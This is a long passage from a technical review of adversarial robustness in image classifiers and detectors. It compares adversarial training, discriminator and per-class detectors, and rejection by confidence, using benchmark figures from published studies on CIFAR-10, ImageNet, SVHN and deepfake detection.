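RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The top CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher robust accuracy, also under AutoAttack, but that result is not on the leaderboard.

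For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual perturbation budget is only 4/255. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the leading model on ImageNet is Swin-L, a vision transformer, with an added component called MeanSparse that removes small variations in the network's features.

| Model | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
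| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figure may be a little too high. On the CIFAR leaderboards, attacks adapted to MeanSparse lowered the robust accuracy of three other models that use it by two to three percentage points. One of them is not in first place on CIFAR-10 because its accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. Bunzel still gives the older number.

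A much larger training set seems to help more on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large vision transformer, trained on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B, that reached a robust accuracy of about 71%. The previous record was about 59.6%, 11.4 percentage points lower.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 also came from adding synthetic training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images. Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect of adding diffusion-generated images on a smaller transformer. Trained only on the original photographs, it had a clean accuracy of 77% and a robust accuracy of 57% under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, these rose to 94% and 74%. This fits Tramèr's argument that robust classification is mainly limited by a shortage of data.

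Even so, many attacks succeed against these classifiers. Under attack, Wu, Song and colleagues' best model misclassifies about 22% of the photographs it would otherwise classify correctly. The figure for Swin-L on ImageNet is about 21%, at half the perturbation budget. These rates also apply only up to the tested budget. Yin and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained for perturbations of up to 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. It misclassified 8% of attacked digits at 0.3 and 94% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose less abruptly, from 53% at 8/255 to 71% at 12/255.

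### The cost in clean accuracy and compute

A made-up example shows why robustness can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two classes using one strong feature and 3,072 weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. Each weak feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.05 in the direction of the correct class. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but a classifier that averages all the weak features is right 99.7% of the time.

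An attacker who can move every feature by 0.1 changes the average of the weak features from 0.05 to −0.05, which makes the classifier wrong 99.7% of the time. Adversarial training would make it ignore the weak features and use the strong one, which a change of 0.1 can't reverse. Accuracy would then be 90% with or without an attack. That is almost ten percentage points lower on unaltered inputs, because the robust classifier can't use the weak features, which are informative but easy to manipulate.

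Bunzel compared 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones to measure how much accuracy they lose on clean images. The 30 ImageNet models, which all had an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture, were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models with an exact counterpart, the average difference was 7.9 points. These averages include older and weaker methods. Newer CIFAR-10 models do better, partly because of the synthetic data, which would probably help ordinary classifiers too.

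Robust models can also be compared with the best ordinary model of any design, which an operator who didn't need robustness could use instead. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model has an accuracy of 91.0%, and Swin-L with MeanSparse is 12.2 points below it. On CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary model gets 99.5%, Wu, Song and colleagues' model is 3.7 points behind. Adversarial training accounts for only part of these gaps, because the best ordinary models also differ in architecture and training data.

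A common variant called TRADES gives the trainer some control over the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times a penalty for any change in the network's output under attack. A larger β should increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy, but Wu, Song and colleagues found that this holds only up to a point. Raising β from 2 to 3 reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and increased robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Raising it from 3 to 6 reduced both.

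The last few points of robust accuracy also take a lot of computation. Wu, Song and colleagues trained on a large group of Google's TPU chips, with a ten-step attack for every image. If one epoch covers 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, their reported speeds imply that a smaller model with 71.3% robust accuracy took about two and a half hours to train. The best model would have taken about 43 hours on the same hardware, 16 times as long, and its robust accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

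Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier leading methods had used more compute than their level of robustness required. But they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with much larger models and datasets. In a small test with people, they estimated a similar limit for humans, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. A change of 8/255 can therefore alter what a 32-by-32-pixel image shows, and a classifier marked wrong on such an image may be giving a reasonable answer.

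### ATD: training a discriminator to keep its verdict

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) begins by attacking existing detectors of unfamiliar images, including the OpenGAN discriminators that Kong and Ramanan selected using real outliers. The normal data were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the outliers came from eight other datasets, including images of digits, flowers, birds and indoor scenes. The attacker knew the detector and tried to make normal images score as outliers, outliers score as normal, or both.

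OpenGAN's pixel discriminator had an AUROC of 0.818 on clean images. With adversarial perturbations of 8/255, the AUROC fell to 0.000 when the attacker changed the normal images and to 0.008 when the attacker changed the outliers. The experiment is close to a direct white-box test of a retained discriminator.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then built ATD, short for "adversarially trained discriminator". It has three parts:

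- **A feature extractor** is a classifier that has already undergone adversarial training, with its last layer removed. It turns each image into a list of numbers that small perturbations should not change much.
- **A generator** produces fake lists of features instead of fake images, which is an easier task.
- **A discriminator** scores a list of features, with high scores for normal data.

Write φ for the feature extractor. The discriminator's training maximises

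$$\underset{\text{normal } x}{\mathrm{mean}} \log \min_{x'} D(\varphi(x')) + \alpha \underset{\text{outlier } x}{\mathrm{mean}} \log\!\big(1 - \max_{x'} D(\varphi(x'))\big) + (1-\alpha) \underset{\text{random } z}{\mathrm{mean}} \log\!\big(1 - D(G(z))\big),$$

where $x'$ is always within the budget of $x$. In the first term, PGD perturbs normal photographs to lower their scores, and the discriminator learns to score them highly anyway. In the second, PGD perturbs real outliers to raise their scores, and the discriminator learns to keep those low. These outliers were photographs of food, a subject absent from the test sets. The third term is the ordinary GAN term for the generator's output, without any attack. The weight α was 0.5.

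Azizmalayeri and colleagues give two reasons for not attacking the generated features during training. The generator already trains to fool the discriminator, so its output is in a sense adversarial without PGD. The generator also keeps changing, which makes training on attacked versions of its output unstable. Their experiment gives only weak support for this choice. In a version of the system that worked directly on images, also attacking the generated images during training lowered AUROC from 0.560 to 0.546 when the test attack changed both normal images and outliers.

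The table gives AUROC at 8/255. The attacks on ATD used 100 PGD steps, and those on OpenGAN used 10.

| Detector | No attack | Normal images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on features, CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| ATD, CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| OpenGAN on features, CIFAR-100 | 0.958 | 0.198 | 0.324 | 0.088 |
| ATD, CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 |

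AutoAttack lowered ATD's scores by less than 0.01 in every case, so its resistance doesn't seem to come from a weak attack. The last column is the hardest test because the attacker moves the two groups towards each other, which effectively doubles the budget. Someone trying to get an unwanted image accepted would usually alter only that image, as in the fourth column.

The clean scores for OpenGAN may be too high. Azizmalayeri and colleagues followed its original instructions and ran the network in training mode, which lets other images in the same batch affect an image's score. They call this a kind of information leakage and removed it from ATD. This may partly explain why Zhang, Yang and colleagues got much lower AUROCs for OpenGAN in their comparison of detection methods.

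Most of ATD's robustness depends on the feature extractor. With features from an ordinary classifier, AUROC was 0.706 on clean images and 0.029 with both groups attacked. With robust features but ordinary training for the discriminator, it was 0.947 on clean images and 0.511 under attack. Adversarial training of the discriminator then raised AUROC under attack to 0.693 and left it nearly unchanged on clean images. So an operator who already has an adversarially trained classifier could get much of the benefit by training a discriminator on its features.

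The version without a feature extractor is closest to the defence examined here, since its discriminator works on pixels. Its AUROC was 0.923 on clean images, 0.789 when normal images were attacked and 0.771 when outliers were attacked, compared with almost zero for OpenGAN's pixel discriminator. Adversarial training can therefore make an image discriminator much harder to fool, at least when the discriminator also trains on real outliers.

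But ATD would not flag the altered cat from the first section. It is trained to treat a perturbed photograph as normal, because a small change doesn't alter what the picture shows. In one experiment, photographs were perturbed with PGD to fool the classifier instead of the discriminator, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 62%. ATD still ranked these photographs as more normal than the outliers 92% of the time, as intended, which is almost the same rate as for clean photographs. An operator who used ATD as the first layer would therefore have a stronger defense only against outliers, and would rely entirely on the classifier to handle perturbed photographs.

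It has not been tested on realistic fakes either. A flower is much easier to tell from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles than a realistic generated cat is. To detect such fakes, the designer would have to replace the food photographs with generated cats and attack those during training. The designer would probably have to freeze the generator first, since Azizmalayeri and colleagues object to attacking its output mainly because it keeps changing.

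### GAT: one detector for each class

*GAT* is designed to reject the altered cat image. It uses an ordinary classifier and a separate detector for every class. If the classifier labels an image "dog", only the dog detector scores it, and the system rejects the image if the score is too low. The label term in D-AD similarly checks whether an image fits the class the classifier assigned.

The dog detector trains on clean dogs, which it should accept, and on perturbed images from all the other classes, which it should reject. If $h_k$ is the detector for class $k$ and $L$ its loss, the objective is

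$$\min_{\theta_k} \; \underset{x \text{ not in } k}{\mathrm{mean}} \; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_k(x'), 0\big) \; + \; \underset{x \text{ in } k}{\mathrm{mean}} \; L\big(h_k(x), 1\big).$$

At each training step, PGD perturbs images of cats, cars and other non-dogs to make the dog detector accept them. The detector then learns to reject the perturbed images. The perturbations target the detector, not the classifier, so the training doesn't depend on how an attacker fools the classifier. PGD never perturbs the dog images, which is why Yin and colleagues originally called the method asymmetrical adversarial training.

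The objective also resembles a GAN's, with perturbed cats and cars in place of the generator's fakes. If the perturbations had no limit, PGD could in theory turn these images into perfect images of dogs, and the detector would end up doing no better than chance, like a discriminator against a perfect generator. The limit keeps the perturbed images close to real photographs of other classes, so the detector can keep improving late in training.

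This may explain why images that the detectors score highly tend to have recognisable features of the class. Yin and colleagues started from noise and raised a detector's score as far as they could, and the resulting images had these features. An adversarially trained classifier, by contrast, could give confident labels to images that a person would find hard to recognise.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues tested each of the first two detectors on clean images of its own class and attacked images of other classes. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the AUROCs were 0.923 and 0.955 under the 40-step attack used in training. Extending the attack to 500 steps lowered them only slightly, to 0.920 and 0.950.

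They also measured how much an attacker had to change an image to evade detection. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images, getting every attacked image past the detectors took an average change of 1.5 in straight-line distance, a modest improvement over 1.1 for the best earlier detector. On MNIST, the distance rose from 3.68 to 5.65.

A system of detectors can be vulnerable even when each detector scores well on its own, because the attacker can choose which one to fool. Suppose each detector wrongly accepts 10% of attacked images, independently of the others. With ten classes, an attacker who starts with an image of a cat has nine other detectors to try, and at least one will accept the image 61% of the time. The ordinary classifier does little to stop this, since an attacker can easily make it output any chosen class.

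Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the released CIFAR-10 detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. They reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for the classifier with detectors, and from 55% to 37% for a version that uses only the detectors. Both results are lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computation required is a major drawback. CIFAR-10 needs ten detectors, each trained with 40 attack steps per update, and the full ImageNet would need a thousand. They tested the robustness of only one detector on ImageNet, the one for dogs. Its AUROC was about 0.97 with a perturbation budget of roughly 5/255.

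### Training on ready-made attacks

Both ATD and GAT attack the current network throughout training. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, used less computation by preparing adversarial images in advance. They retrained five deepfake detectors from scratch on a mix of 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. This is not adversarial training in the sense used here, because the attacks do not adapt as the weights change. (DUMB is the name of an earlier framework for testing attacks when the attacker's data or model differs from the defender's.)

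The detectors separated real faces from manipulated ones, a task similar to that of a GAN discriminator, though they were not discriminators themselves. The attacks were PGD, FGSM and FPBA, which changes an image's frequency patterns as well as its pixels. All had a budget of 9/255. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. The first row gives the average over the five original detectors, and the other rows give the range across the five retrained ones.

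| Attack used in training | PGD succeeds | FGSM succeeds | FPBA succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | at most 0.3% | 7–43% | 11–38% |
| FGSM | 8–72% | at most 1.4% | 25–69% |
| FPBA | 39–66% | 14–48% | at most 6.7% |
| All three | at most 0.2% | at most 4.6% | at most 7.3% |

The near-zero figures are much less impressive than they look, because Serrano and colleagues computed every attacked test image on the five original, undefended detectors and not on the retrained ones. They call the test in this table "white-box" because the attack came from a detector with the same architecture and training data. But an attacker with the retrained detector's weights could run PGD against it directly, and the study doesn't measure how often that would work.

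The second row suggests that the detectors learned to recognise the particular pattern PGD leaves, rather than becoming robust. A detector that resisted every change of up to 9/255 would resist both PGD and FGSM, which has the same budget and is usually the weaker attack. PGD's pattern may even reveal the correct label, because PGD pushes a fake towards "real" and a real image towards "fake". A detector that recognised the direction of the push could give the opposite label.

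Average AUROC on clean test images was 95.4% before training on PGD images and 95.5% after. This is also a reason for suspicion, because robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy on clean images. Serrano and colleagues conclude from the clean scores that catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but clean images can't reveal that failure, which appears under unfamiliar attacks. Their FGSM-trained detectors failed on about half of the PGD images.

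PGD training reduced the average success rate across all three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2%, and the success rate of PGD alone from 99.6% to about 0.1%. The paper's text gives the reduction as 99.6% to 20.2%, which compares the rate for PGD alone before retraining with the three-attack average afterward.

Using several attacks in training helps mainly against those attacks. The average attack success rate was 1.1% against detectors trained on all three. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out of training and tested on it, the rate was 30% to 36%. That is still far better than no defence, but an operator can't know which attack will be missing from the training set.

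The gains mostly disappeared on Celeb-DF, a collection of face-swap videos that the detectors had not trained on. Attacks computed on the original detectors succeeded 53% of the time before retraining, 58% after retraining on PGD images, and 66% after retraining on FGSM images. Some of these errors would have happened without an attack, since the detectors were already much less accurate on clean Celeb-DF images.

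## Whether the two layers together do better than one

A detector and an adversarially trained classifier together usually stop more of a fixed set of attacks than either does alone. The advantage shrinks when the attacker targets both layers. An adversarially trained classifier can also provide some of this advantage without a detector, by rejecting inputs on which its confidence is low.

### System defeat and clean cost

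The system defeat rate is the share of attacked inputs that get past both layers. A system that rejected every input would have a defeat rate of zero, so the rate is of little use without the same system's error rate on clean inputs. That error rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector rejects, plus the share that it accepts and the classifier gets wrong.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, set out a measure that joins the two, called "robust error with detection". It is also the error rate in Tramèr's theorem. If $F$ is the whole system and ⊥ stands for a rejection, a photograph $x$ with the correct label $y$ counts as an error if

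$$F(x) \ne y \quad \text{or} \quad F(x') \notin \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x.$$

The left-hand condition gives the failure rate on clean photographs, and the right-hand one gives the defeat rate under the best possible attack. If the first is 10% and the second is 30%, the joint error is between 30% and 40%, depending on how many photographs fail in both ways.

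Some papers report a conditional defeat rate, which covers only the attacks that fooled the classifier. *When Not to Classify* (2017), which describes the ADA detector, plots both this rate and the system defeat rate. The two can differ a lot if the classifier is robust. If 40% of attacks fool the classifier and the detector misses half of those, the conditional rate is 50% and the system defeat rate is 20%.

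### Why the two error rates can't be multiplied

Suppose a researcher tests both layers on the same 1,000 attacked photographs. The detector misses 20% of them, and the classifier on its own gets 40% wrong. Multiplying these figures gives the share of attacks that defeat the system, 8%, only if the two layers fail independently. The detector would then miss 20% of the attacks that fool the classifier and 20% of those that don't.

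But the defeat rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how many of the 200 photographs that the detector misses also fool the classifier. It is 0% if the classifier labels all 200 correctly, and 20% if all 200 are among the 400 that fool it. The two separate error rates don't determine this overlap, so the researcher has to count the photographs that get past both layers.

Both layers can fail on the same inputs because some attacks are hard for any defence. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021), Fursov, Morozov and colleagues attacked classifiers that predict, for example, a bank client's age group from a list of card purchases. The attacks replaced or added a few purchases. On one dataset, adding about 15,000 attacked lists to the training data helped the classifier resist most attacks, but not Sampling Fool, which uses a language model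 to choose plausible purchases. A separate detector had the same weakness. It was at least 94% accurate on the three other attacks tested, but only 62% accurate on Sampling Fool, where guessing would give 50%. Fursov and colleagues tested the two defences separately, and multiplying their error rates would probably underestimate how often a combined system would fail.

An attacker who optimises against both layers may exceed the 8% and the 20%, because those figures describe 1,000 particular perturbations and the attacker can look for new ones. One perturbation of a photograph might fool the classifier but trigger the detector, while another might pass the detector but leave the label correct. The fixed test counts that photograph as safe, although a third perturbation might both fool the classifier and pass the detector. If the attacker finds such a perturbation for 300 of the 1,000 photographs,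 the defeat rate is 30%.

The classifier's worst-case error limits the defeat rate, since no attack can defeat the system without fooling the classifier. If perturbations within the budget can fool the classifier on at most 40% of photographs, the defeat rate can't exceed 40%, however bad the detector is. This is a good reason to put an adversarially trained classifier behind a weak detector. However, the limit has to be estimated using strong attacks on the classifier, rather than a fixed set of adversarial inputs.

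### Two early combinations

*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) builds a detector around an adversarially trained classifier. Small networks called encoders turn the output of the classifier's early layers into short lists of numbers, so that images of the same class get similar lists. For each new image, the system finds the ten training images with the most similar lists. If the classifier labels the new image "dog" but too many of those ten are cats, the system flags it.

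On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. Ordinary PGD fooled the classifier on 77% of images, but only 20% also got past the detector. Zizzo and colleagues then designed an attack on the whole system, which got past both the classifier and the detector on 49% of images. The detector still helped, since the classifier alone failed on 71% of these images, but it stopped far fewer attacks than the grey-box test suggested.

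The true white-box defeat rate may be even higher. Counting nearest neighbours gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so the attack instead moved each image towards the average position of the target class. A better substitute for the neighbour count might have succeeded more often.

The detector flagged 10.0% of clean SVHN images. Flagged images that the classifier would have mislabelled made up 4.0% of all clean images. The classifier's accuracy on clean images appears to have been 94.8%, so about 1.3% of clean images were accepted and misclassified. In total, about 11.3% of clean images were either flagged or misclassified, compared with 5.2% misclassified without a detector. On MNIST, the same calculation gives about 2.3% with the detector and 1.3% without it.

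*GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) puts the classifier in the generator's place in a GAN-like setup and trains it against a discriminator, which uses the classifier's raw class scores to predict whether the input was attacked. In the GanDef-Comb version, the discriminator remains after training as a second line of defence, with a threshold of 0.5.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adding the discriminator raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.6% to 73.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 64.0%. Liu and colleagues calculate that the combination has the best overall accuracy only when more than 41.7% of inputs are attacked. If 1% were attacked, it would handle about 64% of all inputs correctly, compared with 84% for the classifier alone.

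The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the test was grey-box by the definitions used here, although the paper calls it white-box. The scoring is also slightly unclear. If every flagged attack counts as a success for the defence, adding a discriminator can't reduce accuracy under attack, yet accuracy on MNIST fell from 93.6% to 93.4%. New random starting points for PGD could explain the small difference.

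### Recent combinations

The intrusion detection system in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) also has two layers, but the second is an autoencoder, not a discriminator. Seven classifiers examine each piece of network traffic, and another model combines their answers. If the result is "benign", the autoencoder tries to reproduce the traffic's features. It has learned to do this only for benign traffic, so a large error suggests an attack. The threshold for a large error is the 95th percentile of the errors on validation data.

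Soltani and colleagues also added attacked traffic to the classifiers' training data. They report the detection rate with and without each part:

| Parts in use | NSL-KDD traffic | UNSW-NB15 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers only | 72.4% | 86.1% |
| Classifiers and autoencoder | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Classifiers trained on attacks | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| Classifiers trained on attacks, and autoencoder | 93.0% | 100.0% |

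Most of the gain came from adversarial training. On NSL-KDD, the autoencoder then caught just over a quarter of the attacks that the classifiers still missed. But it can only change "benign" classifications to alarms, so it must also add false alarms, and the comparison doesn't include a false positive rate. On unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic, the full system had an F1 score of 73.6%, while a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reached 81.5%.

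The study used two attacks, and neither targeted the whole system. One came from a GAN trained against its own discriminator and three simple classifiers, and the other was FGSM computed on a separate neural network. The table may not measure resistance to attacks, because the paper's conclusion gives nearly the same final figures for unmodified traffic.

*Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) compares adversarial training to a detector on particle physics data. Its attack, CONSERVAttack, changes simulated collision events but keeps each feature's distribution, and the correlations between features, almost the same across the dataset, so physicists' usual checks would not reveal it. The fooling ratio is the share of events whose predicted label changes.

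When Bechtle and colleagues tested attacks on a classifier that recognises Higgs boson events, the fooling ratio was about 0.7 without a defence. Adversarial training reduced it to between 0.15 and 0.2, and a detector trained on examples of the attack reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08. They never put the detector in front of the adversarially trained classifier, so their results can't show whether the two together would do better than the detector alone.

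The attacker didn't know about the detector, or even the target classifier's weights. Bechtle and colleagues computed most of the attacks on other copies of the network, after finding it very hard to make a classifier that resisted attacks computed on the classifier itself. The detector was also trained on the same kind of attack it faced in the test, which would tend to favour it.

A made-up dataset with only two features illustrates the trade-off between catching attacks and rejecting clean events. The attack moves events from a surrounding ring into a central cluster. It fooled the classifier on 35.4% of events, and the detector caught 56.8% of the attacked events, which reduced the fooling ratio to 15.3%. But the detector also flagged 21% of clean events. Many of the attacks it missed lay deep inside the central cluster, where catching them would have meant rejecting many genuine events.

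*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides a stronger test because the attacker targets both an ordinary classifier and a second network, the verifier, trained to check the classifier's answers. If the classifier labels an image "dog" but the verifier gives "dog" too low a probability, the system flags the image. D-AD's label term works the same way, but the verifier needs no GAN.

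The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and is then trained adversarially. At each step, PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier choose a wrong label, makes the verifier miss the correct one, and gives the classifier internal activity typical of the wrong class. The verifier learns to recover the original label. In ablations, training on these joint attacks accounted for most of the gain in robustness, while imitating the internal activity mainly improved accuracy on clean images.

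On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier, at a false positive rate of about 5.5%. Two attack methods not used in training gave almost the same result. But with a Carlini–Wagner attack limited to a straight-line distance of 3.0, 96% got past. That limit is large for such small images, since changing every value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by only 1.74. On STL-10, whose images are larger, only 38% got past at the same distance limit.

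| System and data | Attack | Fools the classifier | Also passes the detector | Did the attack target both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, SVHN | PGD | 77% | 20% | No |
| Zizzo and colleagues, SVHN | Adaptive PGD | 71% | 49% | Yes, with a substitute for the neighbour count |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 54% | 26% | No |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 100%, by selection | 57% | Yes |

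The two systems attacked on both layers have by far the highest defeat rates. They also differ from the rest in other ways, but the SVHN rows compare the same system under the two kinds of attack.

### A classifier that rejects its own uncertain answers

Comparing a two-layer system with a classifier that must label every input is a little unfair, because the classifier could also reject inputs. The simplest rule is to return no label when the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, is below a threshold. This rule adds almost no computation, so a separate detector should at least outperform it.

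A fair test would compare an adversarially trained classifier alone with the same classifier plus the discriminator, at the same false positive rate and perturbation budget. Each system would also need its own attack. For the classifier alone, the attack should be designed to produce a wrong label with high confidence.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) ran tests of this kind in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They set each threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. They then took the images with at least one perturbed version that passes the threshold, and measured the share that have an accepted version with a wrong label. This error rate can be higher than the system defeat rate because it leaves out images that the system always rejects.

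They also introduced a training method, CCAT, that teaches the classifier to become unsure as the perturbation grows. For an image perturbed by δ, the training target gives the correct label a weight of

$$\lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

and spreads the rest evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the target probability for the correct label is 100% on a clean image, about 41% at a tenth of the budget, and about 10% at half of it. One network therefore does both jobs: it labels clean images and signals doubt about perturbed ones.

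The table gives the error rates. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, just under 8/255, except in the last column, where the attack was limited by straight-line distance. None of the systems had trained on that kind of attack.

| System | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier, rejection by confidence | 48.3% | 59.9% | 98.3% |
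| CCAT, rejection by confidence | 39.1% | 68.4% | 52.2% |
| Ordinary classifier with LID detector | 91.0% | 99.0% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary classifier with Mahalanobis detector | 73.0% | 94.1% | 90.6% |

(Both detectors use the classifier's internal features. LID estimates how many directions the data vary in around an image, and the Mahalanobis detector measures how far the features are from those of each class.)

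Within the training budget, rejecting low-confidence inputs worked much better than either separate detector. But the detectors protected an ordinary classifier, so the results don't show what a detector would add to a robust one. The detectors' poor performance does suggest that a detector can't make up for a classifier that is easy to fool.

Systems that reject inputs also need especially thorough testing. On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. CCAT's error rate was 23.6% under the strongest single attack run, but 39.1% when they took the worst result for each image. The error rate of an adversarially trained classifier rose less, from 52.1% to 56.0%.

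In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) come closer to the fair comparison because they added different rejection rules to an adversarially trained classifier. They set the thresholds to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images, then measured accuracy on the accepted images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy without rejection was about 54%.

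| Rejection rule | Accuracy on accepted images under PGD |
|---|---|
| Gaussian model of the features | 52.7% |
| Density of nearby training features | 53.1% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 54.4% |
| LID | 54.9% |
| Classifier's own confidence | 57.3% |
| Rectified confidence | 58.2% |

The four rules based on features added almost nothing, and all did worse than the classifier's own confidence. Pang and colleagues' method, rectified confidence, multiplies that confidence by a correction from a small extra network that learns to predict when the classifier is wrong. It gained less than one percentage point over plain confidence. The attacks in the table targeted only the classifier, so even these gains were measured against an attacker who ignores the rejection rule.

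Detectors could still be much better. Pang and colleagues tested an ideal case, rejecting images based on the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Accuracy on accepted images rose to 89% under a 10-step attack. An operator can't use this rule because it requires knowing the correct label, but the result shows that a useful second layer needs information about that label that the classifier's confidence doesn't provide.

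Another of their results shows that the choice of attack can make a rejection rule look better than it is. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. The classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.6% without rejection and 84.3% with it. Much of that improvement probably comes from separating untouched images from attacked ones, which is easier than separating attacked images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

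Pang and colleagues' classifier also gives a rough standard for the verifier system, since both use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without any rejection, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 82.7%, and AutoAttack defeated it on about 41% of the images it would otherwise have labelled correctly. The verifier system does worse under attack, with a comparable figure of 57%. But it does better on clean images because it keeps an ordinary classifier with 93.0% accuracy. It mislabels or rejects at most about 12.6% of them, while the adversarially trained network mislabels 17.3%. A better test would match these two rates and use the same attack on both systems.

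No published study seems to have made the fair comparison for a retained discriminator. Results for other detectors give little reason to assume the discriminator would do better than confidence.

### When the layers help each other

Two layers are most useful when they have different weaknesses. In *Deep Latent Defence*, adversarial training handled most small changes to MNIST digits, but the classifier was right on only 12% of images attacked with Carlini–Wagner, which has no per-pixel limit. With the detector added, the system correctly labelled or flagged 96% of them. On SVHN, adding the detector raised the figure from 3% to 99%. But these are grey-box results, and the paper's adaptive attack used only a per-pixel limit, so the gain against Carlini–Wagner might not hold against an attack on both layers.

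Having to fool both layers can also make the attacker's task harder. On SVHN, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that PGD's success rate fell from 96% to 69% when the attack also had to avoid the detector. *When Not to Classify* similarly found that small perturbations rarely fooled the classifier, while large ones were easier to detect. With a false positive rate of 14%, the white-box defeat rate peaked at about 25%, at a distance of roughly 2.9. That figure is somewhat suspect because the paper's detector, ADA, is one of those whose claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known.

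Pang and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, fooling both the classifier and their rejection rule took a per-pixel change about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. Measured by straight-line distance, the change had to be 3.8 times as large. But the altered image had to score above the median for training images, a threshold that would reject about half of ordinary inputs. With a more practical threshold, the attacker would need a smaller increase.

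Larger perturbations could also be easier for a retained discriminator to detect, since Smutny's discriminators were reliable only against large ones. But this holds only if the larger changes lower the discriminator's score, which a white-box attacker would try to prevent.

### When one layer undermines the other

GanDef trains the discriminator to detect attacks from signs in the classifier's class scores, and trains the classifier to remove those signs. Liu and colleagues prove that, at the ideal solution, the scores don't depend on whether the input was attacked. The classifier is then as robust as it can be, but the discriminator does no better than chance. The discriminator is therefore useful as a second layer only to the extent that training falls short of this ideal.

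Training the two networks separately avoids GanDef's conflict, but the designer still has to decide what the discriminator should reject. ATD's discriminator, for example, ignores small perturbations by design.

Rejecting every attacked input wastes some of the benefit of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues point out that adversarially trained classifiers correctly label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images, so it makes more sense to reject likely mistakes than likely attacks. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the classifier would have labelled 600 correctly, but the detector rejects 480 of those if the failures are independent. Zizzo and colleagues disagree, arguing that users in security-sensitive fields would want to know about an attack even when the label is right. An operator could address both concerns by raising an alarm and still returning the label.

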